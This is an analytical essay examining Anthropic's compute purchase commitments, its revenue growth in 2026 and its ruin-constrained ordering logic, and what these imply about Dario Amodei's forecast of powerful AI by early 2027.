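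The first 12 months are the most useful for testing the March 2025 forecast because they include all of late 2026 and early 2027, the forecast's window. Because of lead times, Anthropic has already arranged most of the compute it will have in that year, apart from any machines it can rent at short notice. The $70.7 billion due in that year is about 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter compute spending, but less than its October run-rate revenue of $81 billion. Anthropic could therefore cover the year's compute bill from current sales, with little left for anything else.

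The same bill would have been a huge gamble at the start of 2026, when Anthropic's run rate was $9–10 billion, and the company had already signed some of the contracts behind it by then. But its commitments have grown roughly in step with its sales. They were at most about 11 times the run rate at the end of 2025, and the $900.9 billion total is also about 11 times the October run rate. The match is partly luck, because the two totals are defined slightly differently. Still, a company that sized its contracts by its current sales would produce this pattern without any view about powerful AI.

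Anthropic could also survive a bad year. On September 30 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), about twice the payments due in the first year. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The total, about $228 billion, would be enough to make the scheduled payments until early 2029 if revenue covered every other cost.

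### The revenue needed to pay for it

The $451.6 billion comes to about $106 billion a year over the four and a quarter years from October 2026 to December 2030. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion, the compute bill alone would exceed it by $25 billion a year. Leaders who expected AI to stop improving and their sales to stop growing would have had no good reason to sign these contracts.

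The revenue Anthropic would need depends on how much it earns per dollar of compute. At the $1.50 in Amodei's toy example, it would need about $160 billion a year. It actually earned $2.08 per dollar in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third, and at those ratios it would need $221 billion and $183 billion a year.

These ratios leave room for costs other than compute. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, of which $9.9 billion was compute and $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. The remaining $5.6 billion was a third of revenue, which is also the share that Amodei's ratio leaves after compute. So Anthropic would roughly break even on the contracts it has signed at about $160 billion of revenue a year, if its other costs grew in line with revenue.

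Revenue therefore has to average two to three times the October run rate. Steady growth of 34% a year from October would produce an average of $160 billion, and 51% would produce $221 billion. Anthropic's revenue would reach $280–470 billion a year by the end of 2030. These are very high growth rates for a company of this size, but its revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter alone, according to Nolan.

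All of these figures are far below the trillions of dollars that Amodei thinks even models short of powerful AI could earn. At the ratios above, a company preparing for $1 trillion of annual revenue would want about $480–670 billion of compute a year, roughly five to six times the annual average Anthropic has signed for. Leaders who expect an extremely successful software business would be about as likely to sign these contracts as leaders who expect powerful AI. The contracts are therefore good evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect growth to stall, but weak evidence of any stronger expectation.

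This comparison is fairest for 2027 and early 2028, because Anthropic still has time to order more capacity for 2029 and 2030, and its plans suggest it will. At Amodei's price per gigawatt, $106 billion a year pays for 7 to 11 gigawatts, but the company plans to have more than 15 in 2028. Running 15 gigawatts would cost $150–225 billion a year and need revenue of about $225–470 billion. If Anthropic also had to pay all $175 billion of the agreements with no fixed price before 2031, which is unlikely because deliveries continue into that year, the $106 billion average would rise to $147 billion and the revenue needed to $220–310 billion a year. In both cases, the revenue needed is below $1 trillion.

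The average could also turn out much lower. If every conditional or terminable contract in the November 2 total fell through, and all of that money had been due before 2031, the average would drop from $105 billion a year to $55 billion. Revenue of $82–114 billion would cover that, and Anthropic was already close to the bottom of that range in October. Leaving SpaceX could lower the average further, though not below the roughly $34 billion a year that Anthropic owes the three large cloud companies.

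### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's costs are fixed for much longer than its income. Usage-based services brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the rest. Kahn reports that many customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. But Anthropic owes Amazon a minimum until 2036 and has signed some power contracts for 20 years. It tells investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline.

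Fixed costs turn a moderate fall in sales into a large loss. Suppose Anthropic breaks even on revenue of $160 billion, with $106 billion going to compute and about $53 billion to everything else. If customers then cut their spending by 20%, Anthropic loses $32 billion of revenue while its compute bill stays the same. It would have to cut its other costs by 60% to break even. If it paid for compute only as customers used it, its compute bill would fall by $21 billion, leaving a loss of $11 billion. Anthropic could use the idle machines to train new models, but that would bring in no revenue until customers bought those models.

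Anthropic has begun to address the mismatch by offering business customers lower prices for multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and that set a minimum spend. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, the accounting term for work that customers have contracted for but the company hasn't yet delivered. That was slightly less than one quarter's revenue and about 4% of Anthropic's own purchase commitments at the time. Even customers who expect AI to improve quickly have reason to hesitate, since a better or cheaper model may appear before a long contract ends.

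Most customers have so far bought more without any obligation to do so. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Anthropic also doesn't depend on a few buyers staying, since about 250 customers each spent more than $10 million over the previous year. But it measured both figures during a boom, when customers wanted more compute than it could supply. The figures show that customers like the product, but not how quickly they would leave if a competitor offered something as good for less. Anthropic's prices are already under some pressure. Cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

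The arrival of powerful AI would not necessarily remove this risk. If several companies reached it within months of each other, customers could switch between them, and competition could push prices down while Anthropic's minimum payments stayed the same. Anthropic could then struggle to pay for its contracts even if the forecast came true on time. To be confident of paying, its leaders have to believe both that demand for AI will keep growing and that Anthropic will keep a large share of it.

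## Revenue growth measured against the forecast

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than tenfold a year in the first half of 2026. Growth slowed sharply in August and September, then sped up again in October. Different stretches of a few months can therefore support different views of the forecast. The full series makes a stall in AI progress look unlikely, but it does little to narrow down when powerful AI might arrive.

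### The record from 2023 to October 2026

Anthropic published most of its run rates itself, at first in funding announcements and later in the prospectus. Willison (2026) collected the spring figures and argued that they were credible, because lying to people who had just invested $65 billion would be securities fraud and a later prospectus would expose it. The prospectus supports the spring figures. Anthropic recognized $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter, an annual pace of $46 billion, which is close to the $47 billion run rate it announced in the middle of that quarter.

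The last column of the table shows the run rate Anthropic would have had if it had grown exactly tenfold a year from $10 billion on January 1, 2026.

| Date | Run rate | Recognized revenue in the quarter then ending | Tenfold curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | About $0.1 billion | – | – |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | – | – |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | – | – |
| September 30, 2025 | – | $1.4 billion | – |
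| End of 2025 | $9–10 billion | – | $10 billion |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | – | $13 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | – | $4.7 billion | $18 billion |
| April 6, 2026 | Over $30 billion | – | $18 billion |
| Mid-May 2026 | Over $47 billion | – | $23 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | – | $11.6 billion | $31 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | – | $38 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | About $71 billion | $17.0 billion | $56 billion |
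| October 31, 2026 | About $81 billion | – | $68 billion |

The July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and the first-quarter revenue comes from investor documents described by Fortune (2026). October's run rate is the latest figure available. When the shares began trading on November 19, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) gave revenue only for the nine months to September, and fourth-quarter results will not appear until 2027.

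Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adding 12 times the monthly subscription fees, as Ehsan explains. Usage charges bring in most of its revenue, so four unusually busy weeks can raise the figure a lot. Anthropic also counts everything that customers spend on Claude through cloud companies and books those companies' share as a cost. OpenAI counts only what is left after its partners' share, according to a Goldman Sachs explanation reported by Zhao (赵) in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger next to OpenAI's, but barely affects its growth rate as long as the cloud companies' share of sales stays about the same.

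### Amodei's tenfold curve

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that revenue had grown by a "bizarre" factor of ten every year. He added that this could not go on forever and guessed that the curve would bend somewhat during 2026. The curve is easy to write down:

run rate after m months = $10 billion × 10^(m/12)

The curve reaches $68 billion after ten months, and the actual run rate of $81 billion was 19% higher. If the curve starts from the $9 billion that Anthropic reported for the end of 2025, it reaches $61 billion by October and the lead is 32%. From either starting point, Anthropic grew faster than the curve, although its chief executive had expected it to grow more slowly.

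Nearly all of that lead dates from the spring. In mid-May Anthropic was earning about twice what the curve predicted, and each run rate it has given since has been closer to the curve. Its revenue grew 14% in October, but the curve, which rises tenfold a year, rises 21% a month. If Anthropic kept growing at October's pace, the curve would overtake it around the end of January 2027.

The quarterly figures show a sharper change of pace. Recognized revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Four quarters of growth at the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue by about 36, compared with about 4.6 at the third-quarter rate. These annual figures describe the pace of growth in each quarter and are poor predictions. At 36-fold a year, the $46 billion pace of the second quarter would have become $1.6 trillion by mid-2027, which nobody was forecasting.

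Annualized growth also causes confusion when writers leave out the word "annualized". InterCapital, an investment firm, reports that Amodei told CNBC the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter alone. The run rate slightly more than tripled between the end of December and early April, from about $9 billion to about $30 billion. Tripling every quarter for a year gives 81-fold growth, so Amodei was almost certainly giving an annual pace.

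Growth has slowed before and recovered. The run rate rose from about $4 billion in July 2025 to $9 billion at the end of that year, a pace of roughly fivefold a year and about the same as in the third quarter of 2026. The fastest growth in Anthropic's history came right after that 2025 slowdown. One earlier case doesn't establish a pattern, but it shows that several months at a fivefold pace needn't mean the faster trend has ended.

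Anthropic's revenue has also far exceeded what it told investors to expect. In August 2025 it said it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028, Fortune reported. It had recognized $33.2 billion by the end of September 2026, and its third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, close to its figure for 2028.

Anthropic seems to have made those projections low on purpose, which makes beating them less impressive. In mid-2025 Amodei described himself as "always" very conservative about the business and said he assumed growth would slow, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, calling the AI companies' projections intentional lowballs.

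The projection for 2028 is also odd because Anthropic gave it five months after telling the White House to expect powerful AI by early 2027. Taken literally, the two statements imply that Anthropic will have had powerful AI for at least a year and still have less than $70 billion in revenue. Anthropic may have been cautious with investors, or it may have expected customers to adopt the technology slowly. The people who prepared the projection may also have given the forecast date little weight.

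### August and September 2026

The quarterly growth rate of 47% doesn't show how suddenly revenue flattened, because it compares quarterly averages. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) estimates monthly revenue instead. Anthropic had just told investors that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. A run rate of $65 billion in July implies about $5.4 billion for that month, which leaves $11.4 billion for August and September, or an average of $5.7 billion a month. Blodget concluded that Anthropic barely grew from July to September.

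Blodget published this on October 15, before the prospectus. The later figures are slightly higher but confirm it. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and the run rate on September 30 was $71 billion, only 9% above July's. That is growth of about 4.5% a month, or 1.7-fold a year. July's revenue was already 41% above the second quarter's monthly average, so nearly all of the third quarter's 47% growth had happened by the end of July.

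Then in October the run rate rose by $10 billion, or 14%, a pace that would multiply it almost fivefold in a year. Any explanation of the slowdown has to account for both the two flat months and the recovery.

Price cuts account for only a little of this gap. Adding back the $600 million they cost Anthropic between the quarters raises the third quarter's growth from 47% to 52%, still far below 144%. The $600 million may understate the pressure on prices, since it probably leaves out customers who moved their work to cheaper models from Anthropic or its rivals. Zhao cites an index showing that the price of Anthropic's tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, had fallen to a record low by mid-October.

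Rivals' models probably mattered more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the practical quality of Anthropic's models suffered for a time. By this account, users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some customers worried about how Anthropic's most capable model, Fable, retains their data. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, also names open-source models and Google as competitors, and notes that Google's newest Gemini model beats Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. Blodget cites usage data suggesting that companies were using cheap Chinese models for some of their work.

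But OpenAI also disappointed investors. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, while the market had expected nearly $70 billion, according to Lü (吕) (2026) in *Anthropic营收增速下滑*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Some of the customers Anthropic lost may have gone to OpenAI, but if that were the whole explanation, OpenAI would have exceeded expectations.

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve every customer who wanted to buy. Blodget calls this "a high-quality problem", because sales would recover once capacity arrived. Deutscher reports that demand for computing in the third quarter exceeded Anthropic's plans and that the company had to pay a premium for $5 billion of hardware at short notice. This makes it unlikely that customers had lost interest. However, a company short of capacity has little reason to offer discounts, unless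 its new models are also cheaper to run.

Seasonal demand would explain a weak August, when many people who use Claude at work are on vacation. Blodget doubts that it explains much, since growth should have picked up in September and new products seldom have such strong seasonal swings. The slower second half of 2025 gives the idea some support, though Anthropic has sold coding agents at scale for only two summers.

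The explanation that would worry Anthropic most is saturation, meaning that its heaviest users have bought about as much as they want. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports the payments company Ramp's data on transactions at more than 85,000 US businesses. Spending by the top 1% peaked in July, when Anthropic's revenue flattened. Zhao adds that AI use in Ramp's data kept growing while spending was flat at best, because open models were lowering prices. So the heaviest users may have reached their budget limits while still finding more work for AI.

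October's recovery makes the temporary causes more likely. A weak model, a slow season or a shortage of machines can pass within weeks, while saturation and falling prices should have kept growth low. Mowshowitz predicted on October 28 that growth would pick up in the fourth quarter, and Anthropic published the October figure two weeks later. A single month can mislead, though, especially when the measure is based on 28 days of usage. New customers can also keep total revenue growing after spending by the largest ones has stopped growing. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September, and most of those are too small to be among the top spenders.

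Most of these explanations have no bearing on the forecast. Vacations and delayed data centers are not evidence of what AI models will be able to do in 2027. Sales lost to OpenAI or Google don't count against the forecast either, since Anthropic predicted that powerful AI systems would emerge without saying who would build them, and a better model from a rival is also progress. Sales lost to much cheaper models count slightly against it, because those customers decided that the extra ability was not worth the extra price. Saturation would count against it more, but it would apply only to the models on sale in the summer of 2026, and customers might feel differently about a much more capable one.

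### What customers are paying for

Coding tools explain a large part of Anthropic's growth. Anthropic (2025) reported that Claude Code, its agent for writing software, was generating over $500 million a year within a few months of its full launch in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) put the figure at over $2.5 billion by February 2026, more than double the level six weeks earlier. That was 18% of the company's run rate at the time, but many software companies also build Claude into their own coding tools. Quartz attributes roughly 80% of the February run rate to business customers, with Claude Code as the main attraction.

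Revenue can grow very quickly without powerful AI. Anthropic's run rate rose 160-fold in two years, from $87 million in January 2024 to about $14 billion, with models that Amodei considered clearly short of that definition. He told Patel at the time that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed, and that "we don't have that now".

Coding alone could raise revenue much further. Amodei gave Patel the example of a large company persuading itself to spend $50 million on Claude Code for 3,000 developers, or about $17,000 each. At that price, fewer than five million developers would account for Anthropic's entire $81 billion run rate. If the world has 30 million professional programmers, a rough but common estimate, equipping all of them would cost about $500 billion a year. An AI industry could therefore earn several hundred billion dollars mostly from programming tools,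 and programming is only one of the fields in which powerful AI has to surpass a Nobel Prize winner.

Revenue also rises when AI does the same kind of work in a more expensive way. A chatbot answers a question once, while an agent may read files, run programs and correct its own mistakes for hours. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic's agents use more computing than its other products, and customers who pay by usage get a larger bill. The ability to work alone for hours is progress toward powerful AI, since it is the third condition in Amodei's definition. But the bill depends on how much computing the customer used, whether or not the work was good.

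Willison cites an extreme example from Axios, which quoted an unnamed AI consultant. One of the consultant's clients forgot to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licenses and spent $500 million in one month. If the story is true, the mistake added about $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate that month, more than the company's entire run rate in July 2025. Customers correct such mistakes quickly, so they have little effect over a year, but they are a reason not to read much into one month's growth.

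Because of the diffusion lag, powerful AI could also exist for some time before it shows up in revenue. Even if customers adopted it immediately, Anthropic would run short of compute. If the company kept earning $1.72 to $2.08 per dollar of compute, the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027 would support revenue of about $120–150 billion, however capable its models were. To earn much more, Anthropic would have to raise prices, make its models cheaper to run, move compute from training or find more at short notice.

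A rough calculation shows how revenue growth in 2026 should change someone's beliefs. Suppose that at the start of the year a person gave a 30% chance to AI progress stalling, 50% to steady progress with powerful AI arriving in the 2030s, and 20% to powerful AI by early 2029. Suppose also that growth like that of 2026 had a 5% chance under a stall, 40% under steady progress and 50% if powerful AI was close. After seeing that growth, the person should give about 5% to a stall, 63% to steady progress and 32% to powerful AI by early 2029.

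In this example, powerful AI by early 2029 becomes more likely, mainly because a stall has become so unlikely. The odds of the early date against steady progress toward powerful AI in the 2030s rise only from 2:5 to 1:2. Different starting numbers would give different results, but the early date can't gain much on the 2030s as long as strong sales of coding agents in 2026 are expected in both cases.

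### Revenue figures that would change the picture

The next milestone is a run rate of $100 billion at the end of December 2026, which would complete another year of tenfold growth. To reach it, Anthropic needs to grow by 11% a month in November and December. At October's pace it would end the year at about $105 billion, and at the pace of August and September at about $88 billion. The difference should hardly affect anyone's view of the powerful-AI forecast, because Anthropic could reach either figure by selling more of its existing products.

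Even very high revenue in 2027 might not support the early date. Amodei described to Patel a slow case in which revenue, apparently for the whole industry, reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028, powerful AI arrives that year, and revenue reaches the trillions only in 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI together had a run rate of about $130 billion in the autumn of 2026, although they count revenue differently. The industry has already reached the bottom of that range, more than a year ahead of the slow case and without powerful AI. Industry revenue of $200 billion or $300 billion in 2027 would fit the slow case as well as the fast one.

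A jump in Anthropic's own growth would be more informative. Amodei guessed that powerful AI might let a business already earning hundreds of billions of dollars keep multiplying its revenue by three to five, or even ten, each year. If Anthropic starts 2027 at about $100 billion, tripling would take it to $300 billion by the end of the year. Its contracts provide for at most about $117 billion a year of compute by then, so it would have to earn at least $2.56 per dollar of compute, compared with $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026. Customers would be paying much more for each hour of machine time, as one would expect if the machines had started doing work that only the best human experts could do before. The evidence would be weaker if Anthropic bought more compute or if its models became cheaper to run.

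The definition of powerful AI covers most fields, so high spending outside software would be better evidence for the forecast than another doubling of Claude Code's revenue. An example would be a drug company or an engineering firm spending as much on AI per researcher as software companies spend per programmer. Rising prices would also be stronger evidence than rising volume, but through 2026 the price of a given level of ability fell, as it does when several companies can supply it.

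Weak revenue growth counts against the forecast only if Anthropic has spare computing capacity. A slowdown to 50% growth in 2027 would not be evidence about the models if it happened because data centers opened late. But if growth slowed while Anthropic had idle capacity and was cutting prices, customers would be choosing not to buy more of the best AI available, and it would be hard to argue that this AI was close to a "country of geniuses." Someone who believes the forecast could still blame slow adoption, but that explanation would become less plausible with each quarter of slow growth.

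Amodei also told Patel that he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to earn trillions of dollars before 2030. To reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, Anthropic and OpenAI together would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year from the autumn of 2026, half the pace of Anthropic's disappointing third quarter. If the whole industry were still earning less than $1 trillion by then, Amodei would have been wrong about either the arrival of powerful AI or how quickly customers pay for it. To tell which, people would have to look at what the models could do.

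## The risk of buying compute for a date that slips

Amodei expects the AI industry to earn trillions of dollars a year before 2030, but Anthropic's contracts would support revenue of only a few hundred billion. He says this is because Anthropic has to order compute before it knows what it will earn, and a large enough order would bankrupt it if the revenue arrived later than expected. He argued this at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on December 3, 2025, and gave Patel the numbers behind it in February 2026.

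### Lead times and unknown revenue

Data centers take one to two years to build, so Anthropic had to decide in late 2025 how much compute to buy for 2027. Amodei told the summit that he did not know whether the company would make $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, according to the Sources newsletter report *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. Revenue would have to double from about $10 billion to reach the lower figure and grow fivefold to reach the higher one. If each pace lasted a second year, revenue would be $40 billion or $250 billion by the end of 2027.

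Those two paths differ by only about eight percentage points of monthly growth, 6% against 14%. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said in a May 2026 interview that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different results (transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*). He added that nobody can order a gigawatt and have it delivered the next week. Anthropic's executives call the widening range of results the "cone of uncertainty".

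Amodei's uncertainty is mostly about customers. He told Patel he was highly confident that powerful AI would arrive within a few years, but that the trillions in revenue might follow one year later, or two, or at a stretch five. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2027 could therefore reasonably plan for that revenue to start anywhere between 2028 and 2032, and a five-year contract starting in 2027 might end before the revenue began.

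Amodei also sees a danger in buying too little compute, because customers who can't get enough of a product go to a competitor. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an economics paper on AI investment, describes the same risks on both sides and calls underinvestment an often overlooked danger that could drive users away and make firms lose ground to rivals, including Chinese ones. Rao said that a company short of compute also falls behind in building models.

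Amodei considers buying far too much compute worse, because the bills stay the same when sales disappoint. The risk is greater for Anthropic than for the largest buyers of compute. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, noted that Amazon then planned to invest $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Those companies could use income from shopping, search or advertising to pay for idle data centers for some years, while Anthropic sells only AI.

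Amodei and Rao weigh the risks of buying too much and too little compute slightly differently. Rao said that buying too much puts a company out of business and buying too little leaves it unable to serve customers or stay at the frontier, and called this "the same thing". Amodei's caution about large orders makes sense only if a company can recover more easily from buying too little than from bankruptcy. To some extent it can, by renting machines at short notice for a higher price. Anthropic lost sales to a shortage in 2026 but kept growing.

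### The trillion-dollar example

Amodei described to Patel the risk of buying compute on the assumption that Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. Revenue was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, so at that pace it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027. If Anthropic had therefore ordered $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027, he pointed out, it would have committed to spending $5 trillion, because such contracts run for about five years.

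He then named three ways the plan could fail: revenue could come in at $800 billion, it could grow fivefold a year and reach $250 billion, or growth could run a year late and leave revenue at $100 billion when the machines arrive. Any of these, he said, would bankrupt Anthropic, and "no hedge on earth" could prevent it.

The table shows the shortfall in each case, ignoring every cost except compute. The fourth column shows the shortfall if revenue stays at its starting level for the whole contract. The last column shows the total Anthropic would have to fund before revenue caught up with the compute bill, if revenue kept growing at that case's rate of tenfold or fivefold a year.

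| Case | Revenue at the end of 2027, per year | Shortfall in one year | Shortfall over five years if revenue stays flat | Shortfall if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth, on time | $1 trillion | None | None | None |
| Slightly below plan | $800 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion | About $10 billion |
| Fivefold growth | $250 billion | $750 billion | $3.75 trillion | About $395 billion |
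| Tenfold growth, one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion | $4.5 trillion | About $609 billion |

The five-year contract multiplies the loss only if revenue stays low. If growth merely arrives late, Anthropic takes one large loss and can pay for the remaining years. Revenue of $800 billion would then hardly be a problem, because at tenfold annual growth it would pass $1 trillion in about five weeks. Amodei's claim that even $800 billion means bankruptcy holds only if growth has slowed sharply by then, or if the company also has to pay for everything besides compute.

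Both conditions are realistic. Tenfold growth from $800 billion would bring Anthropic to $8 trillion a year later, a noticeable share of the world economy, and Amodei told Patel that the curve could not continue forever because "the GDP is only so large". Anthropic's other costs have recently been about a third of revenue. At that rate, $1 trillion of revenue would leave $667 billion for a $1 trillion compute bill, so the plan would lose $333 billion a year even if every forecast came true.

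Even so, a one-year delay would mean Anthropic had to raise at least $609 billion within twelve months from people who had just seen it miss its forecast. The argument depends on whether they would provide the money.

Anthropic could not have bought $1 trillion of compute a year. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 67 to 100 gigawatts, and Amodei expected the whole industry to build only 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027. When Patel asked for even more, Amodei answered that the world could not produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027. Anthropic had to choose between smaller amounts. Amodei asked whether a company would gain substantially more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion, and Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion.

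### How a buyer indifferent to ruin would order

The newsvendor problem is the standard model in operations research for orders placed before demand is known. A newspaper seller decides in the morning how many copies to buy. Copies left over in the evening are worthless, and the seller earns nothing from customers who come after the papers sell out.

Let c be the cost of one unit of compute and p the revenue it earns if a customer wants it. One more unit gains p − c if demand is high enough to use it and loses c if it isn't. The buyer should keep adding units until the expected gain equals the expected loss. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) gives the solution:

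probability that demand is no higher than the order = (p − c) ÷ p

The profit margin determines which percentile of demand a buyer should order compute for. In Amodei's simplified example, a dollar of compute brings in $1.50, so the buyer should order enough for the 33rd percentile. At the $2.08 that Anthropic earned per dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, it should order enough for the 52nd.

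Unused compute is worth more than an unsold newspaper because its owner can rent it out or train models on it. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) includes a resale value, s. An unsold unit loses only c − s, and the best percentile of demand to order for rises to (p − c) ÷ (p − s). If Anthropic could recover half the cost of its idle machines, it should order for the 50th percentile at $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute and for the 68th at $2.08.

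A company that wanted only to maximize its average profit would therefore order enough compute for demand near the middle of its expectations. If unused compute has no resale value, the formula gives an order at the 10th percentile of demand only when each dollar of compute brings in $1.11. Anthropic earns far more than that, so thin margins can't explain an order sized for low demand.

### The ruin constraint

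The newsvendor can come back the next morning after a bad day, but a bankrupt company can't. The average hides this difference, because an order that usually makes a fortune and occasionally destroys the company may still have the highest expected profit. A ruin constraint deals with the problem by putting a limit on the chance of destruction:

probability that the compute bill exceeds the money available ≤ 10%

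The money available is revenue after other costs, plus cash and whatever the company can borrow. The constraint means that the bill can't exceed the 10th percentile of that money. The buyer calculates the newsvendor order, then reduces it if it breaks the limit. *Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures* (2018) solves a similar newsvendor problem with a limit on a probability, and its answer also depends on one percentile of demand.

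At the DealBook Summit, Amodei said Anthropic wants to buy only as much compute as it is confident it can afford even in the 10th percentile scenario, according to the fuller quotation in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. He expected the company to be "okay in almost all worlds".

He can't have meant that Anthropic accepts a 10% chance of bankruptcy every year, because a company that took that risk for five years would have a 41% chance of failing if the years were independent. If Anthropic is confident it can pay in the 10th percentile scenario, it presumably has some money to spare there and would fail only in a worse one.

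A company that buys only as much compute as it could pay for in a bad scenario may still have enough for a better one. Suppose the 10th percentile of revenue is $150 billion and other costs take a third of it, leaving $100 billion for compute. If each dollar of compute can support $2 of revenue, the company can support $200 billion of revenue, a third more than in the bad scenario. At $3 per dollar, it could support $300 billion.

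Amodei meant this when he said that his margins determine how much buffer Anthropic has within the cone. It also explains how Rao could say that Anthropic wants to "range towards the top end" of possible outcomes while Amodei plans for the bottom. A company with wide margins can order enough compute to meet most of the demand of a good year and still afford it in a poor one. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough to capture "pretty strong upside worlds", though not the full tenfold growth.

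The constraint also lets orders grow as revenue comes in. At DealBook, Amodei gave the example of AI companies overextending themselves by signing deals until they need to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Eleven months later, Anthropic's contracts required average revenue of roughly $160–220 billion a year up to the end of 2030. This was not necessarily a change of policy, because the same rule allows a much larger order when the 10th percentile is higher. The $200 billion figure was more than 20 times Anthropic's run rate when he spoke and about two and a half times its run rate in October 2026.

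### Two forecasters who place the same order

Two people can disagree by years about when powerful AI will arrive and still buy the same amount of compute under this constraint. Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, each run an AI company like Anthropic. Ada's median date for powerful AI is early 2027, and Ben's is 2035. Each expects their company to earn $1 trillion in 2028 if powerful AI arrives by mid-2027 and customers adopt it at once. Otherwise, they both expect $300 billion if sales grow steadily or $150 billion if sales disappoint.

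This example assumes, for simplicity, that neither company has savings, other costs take a third of revenue, and a dollar of compute supports $2 of revenue. At that ratio, a buyer who uses the newsvendor formula and disregards the risk of bankruptcy would order enough compute for median demand.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of $150 billion in revenue | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of $300 billion | 25% | 80% |
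| Chance of $1 trillion | 60% | 5% |
| Median revenue | $1 trillion | $300 billion |
| 10th percentile of revenue | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Compute order if indifferent to ruin | $500 billion | $150 billion |
| Compute order under the ruin constraint | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Ada would order more than three times as much as Ben without the constraint, but with it both order $100 billion, so nobody could tell from the contracts which of them expects powerful AI next year. Their bad scenarios are alike because a company can have a bad 2028 for reasons unrelated to when powerful AI arrives. Customers may take years to adopt it, or a rival may sell something better.

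The size of the order depends heavily on how likely the bad scenario is. If Ada lowered its chance from 15% to 8% and raised the chance of $300 billion to match, her 10th percentile would rise to $300 billion and she could order $200 billion of compute, even though her median date had not changed. Two people with the same median date could also place very different orders because one worries more about competitors.

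A buyer who follows this rule and orders only $100 billion can't be more than 90% sure of earning $1 trillion. If Ada were that sure, her 10th percentile would be $1 trillion and she could safely order $667 billion. But Amodei never claimed such certainty about the near date. He gave roughly even odds of powerful AI within one to three years, and added up to five more years for the revenue. His 10th percentile falls well within the half of cases in which powerful AI comes later than he expects.

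### Profit as a forecasting error

Fortune reported that Anthropic had told investors it would break even in 2028. Patel found this strange because, if a "country of geniuses" might arrive that year, he thought the company should spend every dollar it could get on making that country larger. Amodei answered with a simplified model in which profit has little to do with a decision to stop investing. In this model, a company makes a profit if it underestimated demand and a loss if it overestimated demand.

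The model follows from buying compute in advance. The company in his example has committed to $100 billion a year of compute and earns $3 in revenue for every dollar of it used for inference. Its compute bill is fixed, so its profit is revenue minus $100 billion.

| Demand from customers | Compute for inference | Compute left for training | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | $10 billion loss |
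| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion profit |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion profit |

Rao said that Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. Once customer demand has reduced research compute to that minimum, further demand adds nothing to profit unless the company raises its prices or gets more compute.

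Patel objected that a company expecting fast progress should use much more than half its compute for training. Amodei replied that the returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of training compute brings a similar improvement. Raising the training share from 50% to 70% provides only 1.4 times as much training compute. He thought that after $50 billion a year on training, the next $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

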